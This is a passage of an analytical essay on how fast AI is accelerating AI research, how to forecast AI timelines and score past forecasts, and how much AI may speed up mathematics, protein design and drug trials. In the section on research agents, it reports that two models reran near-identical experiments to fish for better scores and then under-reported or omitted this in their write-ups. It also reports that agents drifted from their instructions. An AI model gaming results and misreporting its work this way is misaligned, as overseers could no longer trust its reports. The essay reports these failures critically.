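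Anthropic's private estimate was similar. In August it reported publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two in the private version of the report and considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

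### From doubled progress to a tenfold labour speed-up

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made researchers far more than twice as fast. Better software is only one source of progress, alongside training compute, so if compute grows no faster than before, software has to supply all of the acceleration. Labour is also only one input to better software, because researchers need compute to test their ideas.

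The growth rates from earlier in the report, fivefold a year for compute and threefold for software, make the steps concrete:

1. Effective compute normally grows 15-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale this is ln 5 + ln 3, or 1.61 + 1.10 = 2.71.
2. Doubling the pace means 5.42 a year. Compute still supplies 1.61, so software must supply 3.81, which is about 3.5 times its usual 1.10. Software would then improve 45-fold a year instead of threefold.
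3. Suppose labour and experimental compute matter equally, so that the pace of software progress is proportional to the square root of their product. If experimental compute follows its old path, labour must become 3.5², or about 12, times as productive.

Cotra's own figures are a little lower. A two- to threefold speed-up in software corresponds to a four- to ninefold speed-up in labour. Cotra then raises the labour figure to about ten, because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner and AI has to help more and more to keep up the new pace. A tenfold speed-up is like giving researchers ten days for every day that passes outside, not like giving each of them a team of ten to lead.

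The table repeats the calculation for other overall speed-ups and labour weights. The weight assumed in step 3 is one half.

| Overall speed-up | Software speed-up | Labour, weight two-thirds | Labour, weight one-half | Labour, weight one-third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 2.0 times | 2.8 times | 3.9 times | 7.8 times |
| 1.7 times | 2.7 times | 4.5 times | 7.4 times | 20 times |
| 2 times | 3.5 times | 6.5 times | 12 times | 42 times |
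| 3 times | 5.9 times | 14 times | 35 times | 208 times |

The required increase in labour ranges from about threefold to more than 200-fold, depending mostly on the assumptions. Nobody has measured the weight of labour well. The calculation also treats points on Anthropic's index as a consistent measure of effective compute. If the company had simply become better at training for the kinds of tasks in the index, the software speed-up would be smaller. AI may also increase the supply of experiments as well as labour. If AI-written code let the same chips run twice as many experiments, labour would need to rise only sixfold.

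Cotra notes that a tenfold speed-up agrees well with what Anthropic's staff said in October, when they reported that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. But that figure comes from informal polls in which people voted with emoji, and METR regards it as very loose evidence.

Even a twelvefold gain in labour productivity would not show that the acceleration sustains itself. Suppose labour productivity rose from 4 times to 12 times its old level between April and October. If labour makes up half of research effort, total effort rose by a factor of √3, about 1.7, while the ECI rose by perhaps 7.5 points. Effort then rose about 7% per ECI point, half of what Cunningham and colleagues' condition requires. Progress can run at twice its old pace and still depend on more chips and staff every year.

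### What agents achieve on their own

Models look much less impressive when tested on whole research projects. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment at Epoch AI in which models had to match a recent human discovery they had never seen. The discovery was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a training method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 GPU-hours, without internet access, to invent a method that beat a strong baseline.

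Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Fable 5's method failed to improve performance. By a more generous count Sol achieved 35%, but its method slowed training considerably and seems to have been copied from earlier techniques. Both models also reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", yet mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out of its own. A person would have to check every result, which offsets some of the time the agent saves.

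The models had trouble carrying out ideas as well as coming up with them. GPT-6 Astra, which had probably seen the paper in training, scored highest by partly rebuilding the method from memory, but it still fell short of the original. Fable 5.1 began to rebuild the method and gave up after several failed experiments.

Kirgis and colleagues ran a similar test in July, described in *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026). Agents had six days, thousands of dollars of compute and the central questions of two unpublished papers. The papers' original authors graded the agents' work as reviewers would, giving one attempt a 2 out of 6 and the other a 1, both clear rejections. The agents did all the engineering without help but made no real progress on the questions. They misjudged what was worth publishing, failed to abandon dead ends, lost track of their resources, drifted from their instructions and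 responded unimaginatively when a research design failed.

### How both kinds of evidence can be true

These experiments tested whether an agent can complete a project alone, while METR measured how fast a company improves its models when people and agents work together. A researcher who chooses the question and notices a dead end on the first day prevents many of the failures that ruined the agents' papers. This is consistent with METR's conclusion that AI working without people could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training. At OpenAI, more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours needed human intervention, according to The Rundown AI.

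Much of the work of improving a model also consists of small, checkable gains rather than new ideas. In one of Anthropic's internal tests, models try to make training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the code's speed in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A company can gain a lot from such work even while its models remain poor at inventing methods. The project tests were also small, covering three research questions in total, and Anthropic's staff use stronger models than those tested by Epoch AI and by Kirgis and colleagues.

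The failures are harder to reconcile with a twelvefold labour speed-up than with doubled progress. For researchers to work 12 times as fast, the tasks that AI can't speed up must originally have taken no more than a twelfth of their time, or about 40 minutes of an eight-hour day. Choosing directions, interpreting results and checking for errors surely took longer than that, and agents did worst at these tasks.

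When AI makes experiments faster to implement, researchers don't need to choose among them so carefully. An Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more of them. Trying ten ideas can make up for not knowing which one is best. But every extra experiment uses compute, so this kind of acceleration makes research depend more on the supply of chips.

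## Making a forecast and scoring earlier ones

To get a date from the trend, its causes and its limits, a forecaster has to choose an event to predict, turn the evidence into a probability, and allow for several different futures. Past forecasts give some guidance on how to do this well.

### Choosing the event and the method

A forecast can be scored only if people who disagree about AI would later agree on whether it came true. "Human-level AI by 2030" fails this test. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) reports that AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of every occupation. Adoption alone surely wouldn't take 69 years, so much of the gap must come from the wording.

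A better event to forecast specifies a test, a threshold, a success rate and a deadline. For example, the event could be that by the end of 2030, an independent evaluator reports a model with an 80% time horizon of at least 167 hours, about a month of work. Since METR is already running out of long tasks, the forecaster should also say what would count as the event happening if nobody can measure a time horizon that long.

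The simplest forecasting method is to extend a trend. It needs few assumptions, but it fails when the causes of the trend change. In late 2025 the leading AI companies' revenue was about $20 billion a year and growing 4.1-fold annually. The AI Futures Project notes that if this trend continued, revenue would reach $100 trillion a year, most of today's world output, around the end of 2031.

Modelling the inputs to AI progress can account for limits on compute and for AI's contribution to research, but many of the numbers in the model are guesses. Experts can consider things that no model includes, but they disagree. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a pilot study that asked how likely AI was to make as much progress in two years as it did from 2018 to 2024. The median answer was 20% among specialists in AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters, who are generalists with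 strong forecasting records.

### Four scenarios for 2030

The same report uses four scenarios from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) describes each scenario and attaches a rule for extending the time horizon.

| Scenario | AI in 2030 | Rule for the time horizon | Historical parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
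| Stalls | Does tasks of several hours, unreliably | Doubles once more, then stops | Speed of passenger aircraft |
| Slows | A useful assistant on well-defined tasks | Each doubling takes 30% longer | Discovery of antibiotics |
| Continues | Does many month-long professional tasks on a computer | Doubling time stays the same | Moore's law |
| Accelerates | Matches or surpasses humans at cognitive tasks | Each doubling takes 10% less time | DNA sequencing |

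Hobbs and colleagues consider all four scenarios plausible and assign no probabilities to them. They call the 10% figure relatively arbitrary, but the date of the accelerating scenario depends heavily on it. That scenario would arrive in 2027 if each doubling came 30% faster, in 2034 if each came 3% faster, and in 2037 with no acceleration.

The evidence behind the rules ends in October 2025, so results from 2026 can test them. GPT-5's time horizon in August 2025 was 214 minutes on METR's revised tasks. Under the stalling rule, no model would ever exceed about 7 hours. Under the continuing rule, with a seven-month doubling time, the best model would have reached 6.5 hours by February 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours. Its confidence interval included both 6.5 and 7 hours, but METR could set no upper limit for Claude Mythos 5 in June. A stall at the 2025 level is therefore almost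 ruled out, though progress could still stall at a higher level. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) lists continued growth in capabilities as a finding rather than one of several possibilities.

Other results from 2026 favour the two faster scenarios. The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in about a year, and METR found that Anthropic's rate of progress had roughly doubled. But training compute can't keep growing fivefold a year for long, OpenAI's spending on compute is outpacing its revenue, and agents still fail at open research questions.

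The next table turns this into a forecast of the event defined above. The starting weights and the chances are my rough judgements, and I encourage readers to substitute their own.

| Scenario | Weight in late 2025 | Chance of seeing the 2026 evidence | Updated weight | Weight allowing for a compute slump | Chance of the event |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stalls | 10% | 2% | under 1% | under 1% | 1% |
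| Slows | 30% | 15% | 12% | 34% | 30% |
| Continues | 40% | 50% | 52% | 39% | 85% |
| Accelerates | 20% | 70% | 36% | 27% | 98% |

Each updated weight is the starting weight times the chance of the evidence, divided by the sum of the four products. In the next column, a quarter of the weight on the two faster scenarios moves to the slowing one, to account for an assumed one-in-four chance that growth in compute drops sharply before 2030. Multiplying these weights by the last column and adding the results gives a probability of about 70%. If the chance of a sharp drop were one in two, the probability would be 56%.

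The 30% in the slowing scenario comes from a calculation. If Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon doubled in 131 days, and each later doubling took 30% longer than the one before, the 80% horizon would reach 167 hours in early 2031, just too late.

### Forecasts from hardware and brains

The oldest forecasts compare the speed of computers with that of the human brain. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted human-level AI on supercomputers by 2010 and on personal computers by 2030. The first date was wrong. By 2010 supercomputers were faster than Moravec's estimate of the brain, but nobody knew how to program one to think. In 1999 he changed his forecast to 2040. Since 1999 the inventor Ray Kurzweil has predicted human-level AI by 2029, and since 2001 Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, has given it a 50% chance by 2028.

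The AI Futures Project thinks this method has a surprisingly good record compared with other predictions from the time. That is a fair assessment of Kurzweil and Legg, whose dates seemed eccentric for years and no longer do, though neither forecast has come true yet.

Cotra's 2020 report estimated how much compute it would take to train a system like the brain, which is a better basis for a forecast than the compute needed to run one. It counted algorithmic progress as extra compute. Its median date for transformative AI, meaning AI with at least as large an effect as the Industrial Revolution, was 2050. In 2022 Cotra moved the date to 2040, partly by lowering the bar to AI that automates AI research, since that might be enough to bring about the larger effects.

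Nobody can score those dates yet, but we can check the assumptions behind such models. The researcher Tom Davidson later used the same method, added the automation of research, and predicted human-level AI in 2040. Compute and algorithms have both improved faster than he assumed. With current figures, his model gives a median date in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

### Surveys and benchmark forecasts

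In a 2022 survey, AI researchers predicted that machines would outperform humans at every task by about 2060. In the 2023 survey, conducted after ChatGPT came out, their date was 2047, 13 years earlier. LEAP's *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* (2026) found that expectations were still rising, with both groups predicting more impact from AI than they had nine months before.

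Short-range forecasts are more informative because we know the results. In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts for MATH, a benchmark of competition problems on which the best model then scored about 7%. The forecasters expected the best score to reach about 13% by June 2022 and about 50% by 2025. Google's Minerva model scored 50% in June 2022.

Experts later also underestimated progress on FrontierMath. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, they gave even odds that models would score 55% by 2027 and 75% by 2030. GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the benchmark's hardest tier in September 2026.

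The forecasts for 2025 were better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scored forecasts from 421 people, most of whom worked in AI and expected it to advance quickly.

| Question about the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 73% |
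| FrontierMath | 40% | 41% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's biggest problem | 2% | 0.6% |

Forecasts given as probabilities need a different score. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Zero is perfect, and anyone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The same people gave median chances of 60%, 30% and 65% that OpenAI would raise its risk ratings for cyberattacks, for biological and similar weapons, and for model autonomy. OpenAI raised all three, so the score is (0.16 + 0.49 + 0.12)/3, or 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% every time. Three questions are too few to judge anyone by, but the low forecast for biological weapons was a serious kind of error.

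A plain count of hits is less informative than a score based on probabilities. The State of AI Report graded 69 of its own yearly predictions and counted 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Without probabilities, we can't tell whether a 48% hit rate is good, because we don't know how hard the predictions were.

### AI 2027 and its revisions

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is unusually easy to score because it makes many numerical predictions. In the scenario, AI automates all coding early in 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. The accompanying forecast extrapolated the trend in METR's time horizon and assumed that AI would contribute increasingly to AI research.

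The scenario's dates were never the whole team's median forecast. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says the timeline was close to lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median when the writing began. Lifland's own median for a superhuman coder was 2030. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed* criticizes newspapers for later comparing the team's old most likely date with its new medians. That is a scoring error, because a long tail of late possibilities puts the median after the most likely date even if nobody has changed their mind.

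| Prediction in *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|
| 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue reaches $18 billion in late 2025 | About $20 billion |
| A $500 billion valuation in June 2025 | OpenAI reached it in October |
| The leading company's annualised revenue reaches $55 billion in 2026 | About $68 billion at Anthropic's third-quarter rate |
| AI makes software research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026 | Perhaps 2.7 times at Anthropic in October |

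The last result is the least certain, because it depends on METR's guess about how much of Anthropic's acceleration came from AI.

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) concluded in February that progress on the measurable predictions was about 65% as fast as in the scenario. By August the estimate was 70% to 90%, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The scenario's clearest misses were political. China had not merged its AI projects by mid-2026, and a survey of what worries Americans showed no rise in concern about AI.

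The team's forecasting model did worse than the scenario. Its December 2025 replacement moved the median date for a superhuman coder three to five years later, mostly because the team fixed the old model, not because of new evidence. The old model did not account for software gains getting harder to find, left out the compute needed for experiments, and contained a bug that exaggerated how much AI would speed up research on the way to a superhuman coder. FutureSearch (2025), which co-wrote the original forecast, had expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long to arrive as the other forecasters expected.

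AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved the forecasts earlier. Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder, an AI that a company would rather keep than its human programmers, went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's went from early 2032 to mid-2030. By the autumn, Lifland and colleagues thought AI that could also replace human researchers would probably arrive in 2027, so a reader who had dismissed the original date after the December correction had reason to reconsider within a year.

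### Predictions of a wall

Sceptics' forecasts should be scored too. In November 2024 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Reuters that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued. This holds up well as a claim about pretraining at the time, since OpenAI's pretraining loss barely moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. But many people took it as a forecast for AI in general, and that forecast failed. Todd points out in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the faster trend in capabilities began in early 2024, just as people were saying that pretraining had hit a wall. Progress in pretraining then sped up in 2026.

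The psychologist Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of language models, predicted that 2024 would bring no massive advance, that GPT-5 would disappoint or not appear, that there would be price wars, and that no one would find a robust way to stop models from making things up. He was right about GPT-5, prices and errors. But OpenAI introduced o1 and o3 that year, and o3 raised the best score on FrontierMath from 2% to about 24%. Most people would call that a massive advance, and Marcus could dispute it only because he hadn't specified what would count as one.

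In 2025 the argument was about GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Hobbs and colleagues report that users of a popular comparison site didn't prefer either model to versions of the older GPT-4o. Yet GPT-5 scored 99.6% on a mathematics competition where GPT-4o scored 42%, and it could do 26-minute coding tasks at 80% reliability, compared with 2-minute tasks for GPT-4o. People who used chatbots for ordinary questions had little chance to notice these gains. Wiblin (2026) recalls that in the second half of 2025, people began to expect powerful AI much later than they had before. Measured progress didn't slow in those months or the following year.

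Some optimists also expected a slowdown. In December 2025, Kokotajlo thought one was more likely than not within a year or two, because reinforcement learning would become too expensive to keep expanding so quickly. The first year has passed without a slowdown.

### Errors that recur

Forecasters predicted scores that were too low on MATH, FrontierMath and Cybench. Even Kokotajlo's 2021 essay *What 2026 Looks Like*, which was remarkably accurate overall, predicted that AI would beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* notes that this happened in 2022. But forecasters can also overcorrect. *AI 2027* and the 2025 survey both predicted scores that were too high on SWE-bench Verified.

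Effects outside the test usually come more slowly than people expect. The 2021 essay predicted a rise in AI propaganda that did not happen, and the forecasts of public alarm were also premature. Revenue is an exception. The 2025 survey underestimated it by almost half, while Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, overestimated it, predicting annualised revenue of $100 billion by mid-2026. The highest-earning company reached about $60 billion, according to *How did Leopold do?*. Revenue probably grows faster than other effects because customers can start paying at once, without waiting for a government or the public to respond.

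A vague forecast is hard to prove wrong, whether it comes from an optimist or a sceptic. Anthropic predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* had to write its own definition before it could give this a probability of about 6%. In October, METR found that AI working alone could not yet contribute much to the most important parts of training, which suggests that the low figure was right.

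### How the same data lead to different dates

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* offers a model simple enough to show where people disagree. It takes coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers, and assumes that the uplift minus one doubles at a steady rate until AI can replace the programmers. Kokotajlo's median estimates are an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of five months and a replacement threshold of 20. The uplift minus one must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19, or 4.2, doublings. That is 21 months, which gives a date of about May 2028.

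| View of the evidence | Uplift now | Doubling time | Threshold | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes Anthropic's staff survey literally | 4 | 3.5 months | 20 | 9 months |
| Kokotajlo | 2 | 5 months | 20 | 21 months |
| Kokotajlo, with a higher threshold | 2 | 5 months | 32 | 25 months |
| Discounts the survey heavily | 1.6 | 8 months | 20 | 40 months |

The 1.6 in the last row is an estimate by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which Todd cites. The eight months are invented. All four rows are compatible with the same survey, because nobody knows how much the staff exaggerated. The threshold matters least, although it sounds like the most speculative number.

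For forecasts based on time horizons, the shape of the curve matters more. In December 2025 Kokotajlo's version of the model gave 2029 if each doubling got easier and 2034 if none did. The 2034 date became 2030 with the faster doubling time of recent years.

People can also agree about every future benchmark score and still disagree about when human-level AI will arrive. Epoch AI contrasts Lifland, whose median was then about 2031, with Ege Erdil, co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, who expected it to take decades. They differ mainly on how well benchmark scores measure ability in real work. In the 2025 survey, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 and people who expected it later forecast the benchmarks about equally well, so another year of accurate benchmark forecasts would not settle the argument. Regular trials of how much AI speeds up real projects would be a better test.

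## Estimating the benefits to science and medicine

Even if we could forecast AI capabilities correctly, we still wouldn't know how soon they would improve anyone's health. The boldest well-known estimate is in Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, which predicts that AI could compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years.

The essay's timeline begins with the arrival of "powerful AI", which it defines as a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, works alone for days or weeks, and runs as millions of copies, each 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. After that, the essay predicts treatments for nearly all infectious diseases, a 95% reduction in cancer, prevention of Alzheimer's and a human lifespan of 150 years. It presents all of these predictions as educated guesses.

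In September 2026, Amodei restated the claim as cures for most major diseases "in the next 5–10 years", counting from that date rather than from the arrival of powerful AI. If powerful AI arrived in 2028, the original deadline would fall between 2033 and 2038, while the new one falls between 2031 and 2036.

### Marginal returns to intelligence

Amodei suggests asking how much being smarter helps with a task, and how soon. He calls this the marginal return to intelligence. It falls when something else limits the work, just as an extra pilot is little use to an air force with no spare planes.

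Amodei lists five obstacles that can slow AI's contribution to science and medicine. Cells, animals and machines work at their own speed. Data may be missing, as in particle physics, where theorists have too few measurements to choose between their ideas. Some systems are too chaotic to predict far ahead. People impose limits through laws, habits and the duty not to harm patients. Finally, nothing can get around the laws of physics. Amodei expects AI to overcome many of the other obstacles eventually, for example by inventing a test on cells that replaces an experiment on animals.

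His case for a tenfold speed-up starts with his estimate that about one major discovery a year, often a new tool such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR, drives more than half of all progress in biology. The same few researchers often make several of these discoveries, which suggests skill rather than luck. Many could also have been made earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise that they could edit genes with it. Most of these discoveries don't depend on one another, so AI could work on many at once.

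CRISPR is a good example for Amodei because what was missing was an idea. But the idea looks easier in hindsight than it was, since bacteria have many odd features and nothing marked this one as valuable. Researchers who succeed repeatedly may also have better laboratories and more money.

Suppose he is right about the tenfold rate, but these discoveries drive only half of progress and the other half continues at its old pace. Overall progress would then be 5.5 times as fast, and ten years would bring 55 years' worth, near the bottom of his range.

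His prediction for cancer goes further than his premises support. He notes that cancer death rates have fallen by about 2% a year. At that rate they would fall by 64% in 50 years and 87% in 100, and a 95% reduction would take 148 years. His prediction about lifespan has a similar weakness. Life expectancy nearly doubled in the 20th century mostly because fewer children died, as he acknowledges, so the increase is weak evidence about whether anyone can slow ageing.

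### Finding the slowest step

To estimate how much AI could speed up a field, split its work into steps that have to wait for one another. Then decide how much faster AI could make each step, and add up the new times. If a step takes a share *f* of the total time and AI makes it *s* times as fast, the whole process becomes

1/(*f*₁/*s*₁ + *f*₂/*s*₂ + …)

times as fast. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. The slowest remaining step soon dominates the sum.

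Suppose a drug takes 4 years of laboratory work and then 8 years of trials and regulatory review.

| Change | Laboratory | Trials and review | Total | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 years | 8 years | 12 years | – |
| Laboratory work ten times as fast | 0.4 | 8 | 8.4 | 30% |
| Laboratory work instant | 0 | 8 | 8 | 33% |
| Laboratory work ten times as fast, trials and review halved | 0.4 | 4 | 4.4 | 63% |
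| Everything ten times as fast | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 90% |

Once laboratory work is ten times as fast, speeding it up further saves almost no additional time. The possible savings are even smaller for cancer drugs. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites an average of 10.8 years for the three phases of trials, so making laboratory work ten times as fast would cut total development time by only 24%.

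Medicine as a whole could still advance faster than the development of any single drug. AI could design a thousand drugs at once, and hospitals could test many of them in parallel if they had enough patients and money. But parallel work doesn't help when researchers need the results of one trial to design the next drug. If each drug takes 12 years to develop and test, researchers can complete about four such rounds in 50 years. To fit four rounds into ten years, they would have to finish each in two and a half years.

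Amodei imagines about one year per drug and "a few tries", so his numbers are consistent. But they require trials that take months instead of years, and his forecast depends on this assumption more than any other.

### Mathematics and computer science

Mathematics requires no clinical trials, and a computer can often check an answer in far less time than it took to find. Three results from 2026 show how much AI can achieve under these conditions.

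In September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. The equations describe how fluids flow, and the proof shows that they can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, and a computer checked it, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen. The dispute matters for judging how much of the idea came from AI, but it doesn't affect whether the proof is correct.

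In October OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT. The goal of the puzzle is to determine whether *n* variables can each be set to true or false so that they satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three variables. Trying every combination takes 2ⁿ attempts, and according to the hypothesis, no method could avoid this kind of exponential growth. Fortnow (2026) reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* that the result came with a proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every logical step. Other researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

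The third result is a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, found with Anthropic's Fable. The conjecture is that if a polynomial map's Jacobian determinant is a nonzero constant, another polynomial map can undo it. Checking a counterexample means computing the determinant and confirming that the map sends two different points to the same place. Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, notes that this one is extremely quick to check, although brute force would have been very unlikely to find it.

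### Protein design

Biology comes closest to these conditions when a laboratory can test many designs cheaply. In November 2026 OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported that general-purpose models can design new proteins using reasoning and code, work that people usually do with specialised biology models.

In the main experiment described in *GPT設計蛋白質 35個測出結合訊號* (羅, 2026), researchers gave GPT-6.2 the three-dimensional structures of five proteins and marked where a new protein should attach. GPT-6.2 wrote programs that designed small proteins to fit. Specialised models then supplied the amino-acid sequences and helped choose which candidates to test. OpenAI's partner Onava made and tested 322 designs, and 35 of them (10.9%) showed signs of binding. Eighteen of the 35 were for one target, the inflammatory protein IL-17A, and only one was for TrkA,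 a receptor involved in pain.

The paper that introduced RFdiffusion, a specialised design model, reported a rate of 19%, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026). The comparison is rough because some targets are much harder than others. GPT-6.2 did better at the easier task of rewriting the sequences of existing proteins. In one test, 128 of 182 redesigned antibody fragments bound their target.

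A success rate of 11% is already useful in a laboratory. If each design independently had an 11% chance of binding, testing 26 of them would give a 95% chance of finding at least one that binds. But *OpenAI Says GPT-6 Can Design Proteins* (Faisal, 2026) points out that a protein that binds is still far from being a working drug. Researchers still have to find out whether the proteins attach to anything else, remain stable, have the intended biological effect and are safe.

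### AI-designed drugs in trials

No drug discovered or designed by AI had full approval from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) as of October 2026, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*. The table combines the tracker's FDA figures for ordinary drugs with Jayatunga and colleagues' count of AI-discovered drugs, as described in *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine*.

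| Phase | Main question | Length | Ordinary drugs that move on | AI-discovered drugs that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Is it safe, and at what dose? | Several months | About 70% | 21 of 24 |
| 2 | Does it seem to work? | Several months to 2 years | About 33% | 4 of 10 |
| 3 | Does it work better than the alternative? | 1 to 4 years | 25–30% | Not counted |

*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* explains the pattern by what each phase tests. Phase 1 mostly tests whether the body tolerates the molecule and how long it lasts there. Phase 2 tests the biological theory that acting on a particular target will help patients. AI seems to have become good at making molecules that the body tolerates and that last long enough, but not yet better at choosing which targets they should act on.

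That explanation fits the data, but the samples are tiny. The 95% confidence interval is 68% to 97% for phase 1 and 12% to 74% for phase 2. The phase 2 range is compatible with AI drugs doing much worse than ordinary ones or twice as well. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* also cites an argument by Bender and colleagues that most AI projects work on well-understood biology, where safety problems are less likely. If so, the good phase 1 results partly reflect easier projects.

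Raising the success rate in phase 1 also has a limited effect on how many drugs get through trials. At the FDA's rates, about 6 of every 100 drugs that enter trials pass all three phases. Raising the phase 1 rate to 21 in 24 would increase that to 8, while doubling the phase 2 rate would increase it to almost 13.

The drug closest to approval is zasocitinib, a psoriasis treatment on which the FDA should decide in early 2027. It beat Bristol Myers Squibb's Sotyktu in a direct comparison (Gardner, 2026, *Takeda’s $4B TYK2 drug tops Bristol Myers’ Sotyktu in head-to-head test*). Both drugs act on the protein TYK2, so zasocitinib is evidence that computers can help design a better molecule for a target that researchers already knew was useful. Whether it counts as an AI drug is disputed, because Nimbus, which discovered it, combined machine learning with physics-based simulation.

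Rentosertib is a better test of whether AI can find new biology. Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose the target, a protein called TNIK, and to design a molecule that blocks it. The drug is for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* puts the time from finding the target to choosing the drug candidate at roughly 18 months. The usual time is three to five years, according to *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop*.

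*A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* describes the phase 2a trial, which divided 71 patients into four groups for 12 weeks. *The Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis* reports that the amount of air patients could breathe out rose by 98.4 millilitres in the highest-dose group and fell by 20.3 millilitres in the placebo group. A difference of 119 millilitres would matter to patients if it lasted, but each group had only about 18 people, and 12 weeks is short for a disease that worsens over years. In September 2026, Insilico Medicine (2026) announced that it had treated the first patient in a phase 3 trial.

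Other AI drugs have failed. *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026) reports that Verge Genomics' treatment for the nerve disease ALS didn't get beyond an early trial. *AI in Drug Discovery* reports that Recursion's REC-994 showed limited benefit and that BenevolentAI cut 30% of its staff after its lead drug disappointed. Most ordinary drugs fail too, so these few failures don't show that AI drugs are worse.

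### From theorems to treatments

Inferring from AI's results in mathematics that cures will soon follow assumes that AI is as good at finding ideas in biology as it is in mathematics, and that those ideas will become treatments about as quickly as a proof establishes a theorem.

The first requirement has some support, since the GPT-6 models that do so well at mathematics can also design proteins. But a mathematician can give a model a precisely stated problem and use a proof checker to verify the solution, whereas much of the difficulty in biology is deciding which question to ask. Agents did badly at open research questions even in machine learning, where experiments take hours or days, so there is little reason to expect them to do better where experiments take months.

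Most of medicine does not meet the second requirement. If all 10,000 agents worked on Navier–Stokes for the full 88 hours, they did about 100 years of work in less than four days. They could do this because none had to wait for a cell to divide or a patient to recover. A 12-week drug trial takes 12 weeks however many agents analyse it. Rentosertib's phase 2a results came in 2024, and the first phase 3 patient received the drug at least 20 months later, a longer wait than the 18 months it took to find the target and choose the molecule.

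The inference works best for parts of biology, such as protein binding, where a cheap test gives a result within days. Progress there could be almost as fast as in mathematics, and better laboratory tools would eventually help medicine too.

Some critics think Amodei is too cautious. They expect AI to become far more capable than the best scientists, and robots to run experiments at least ten times as fast as people do. Amodei replies that AI will keep getting smarter but that the other limits will matter more and more. Robots would help with experiments delayed by a shortage of lab workers, but they couldn't shorten a study that has to wait for mice to age.

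### Faster trials, simulation and regulation

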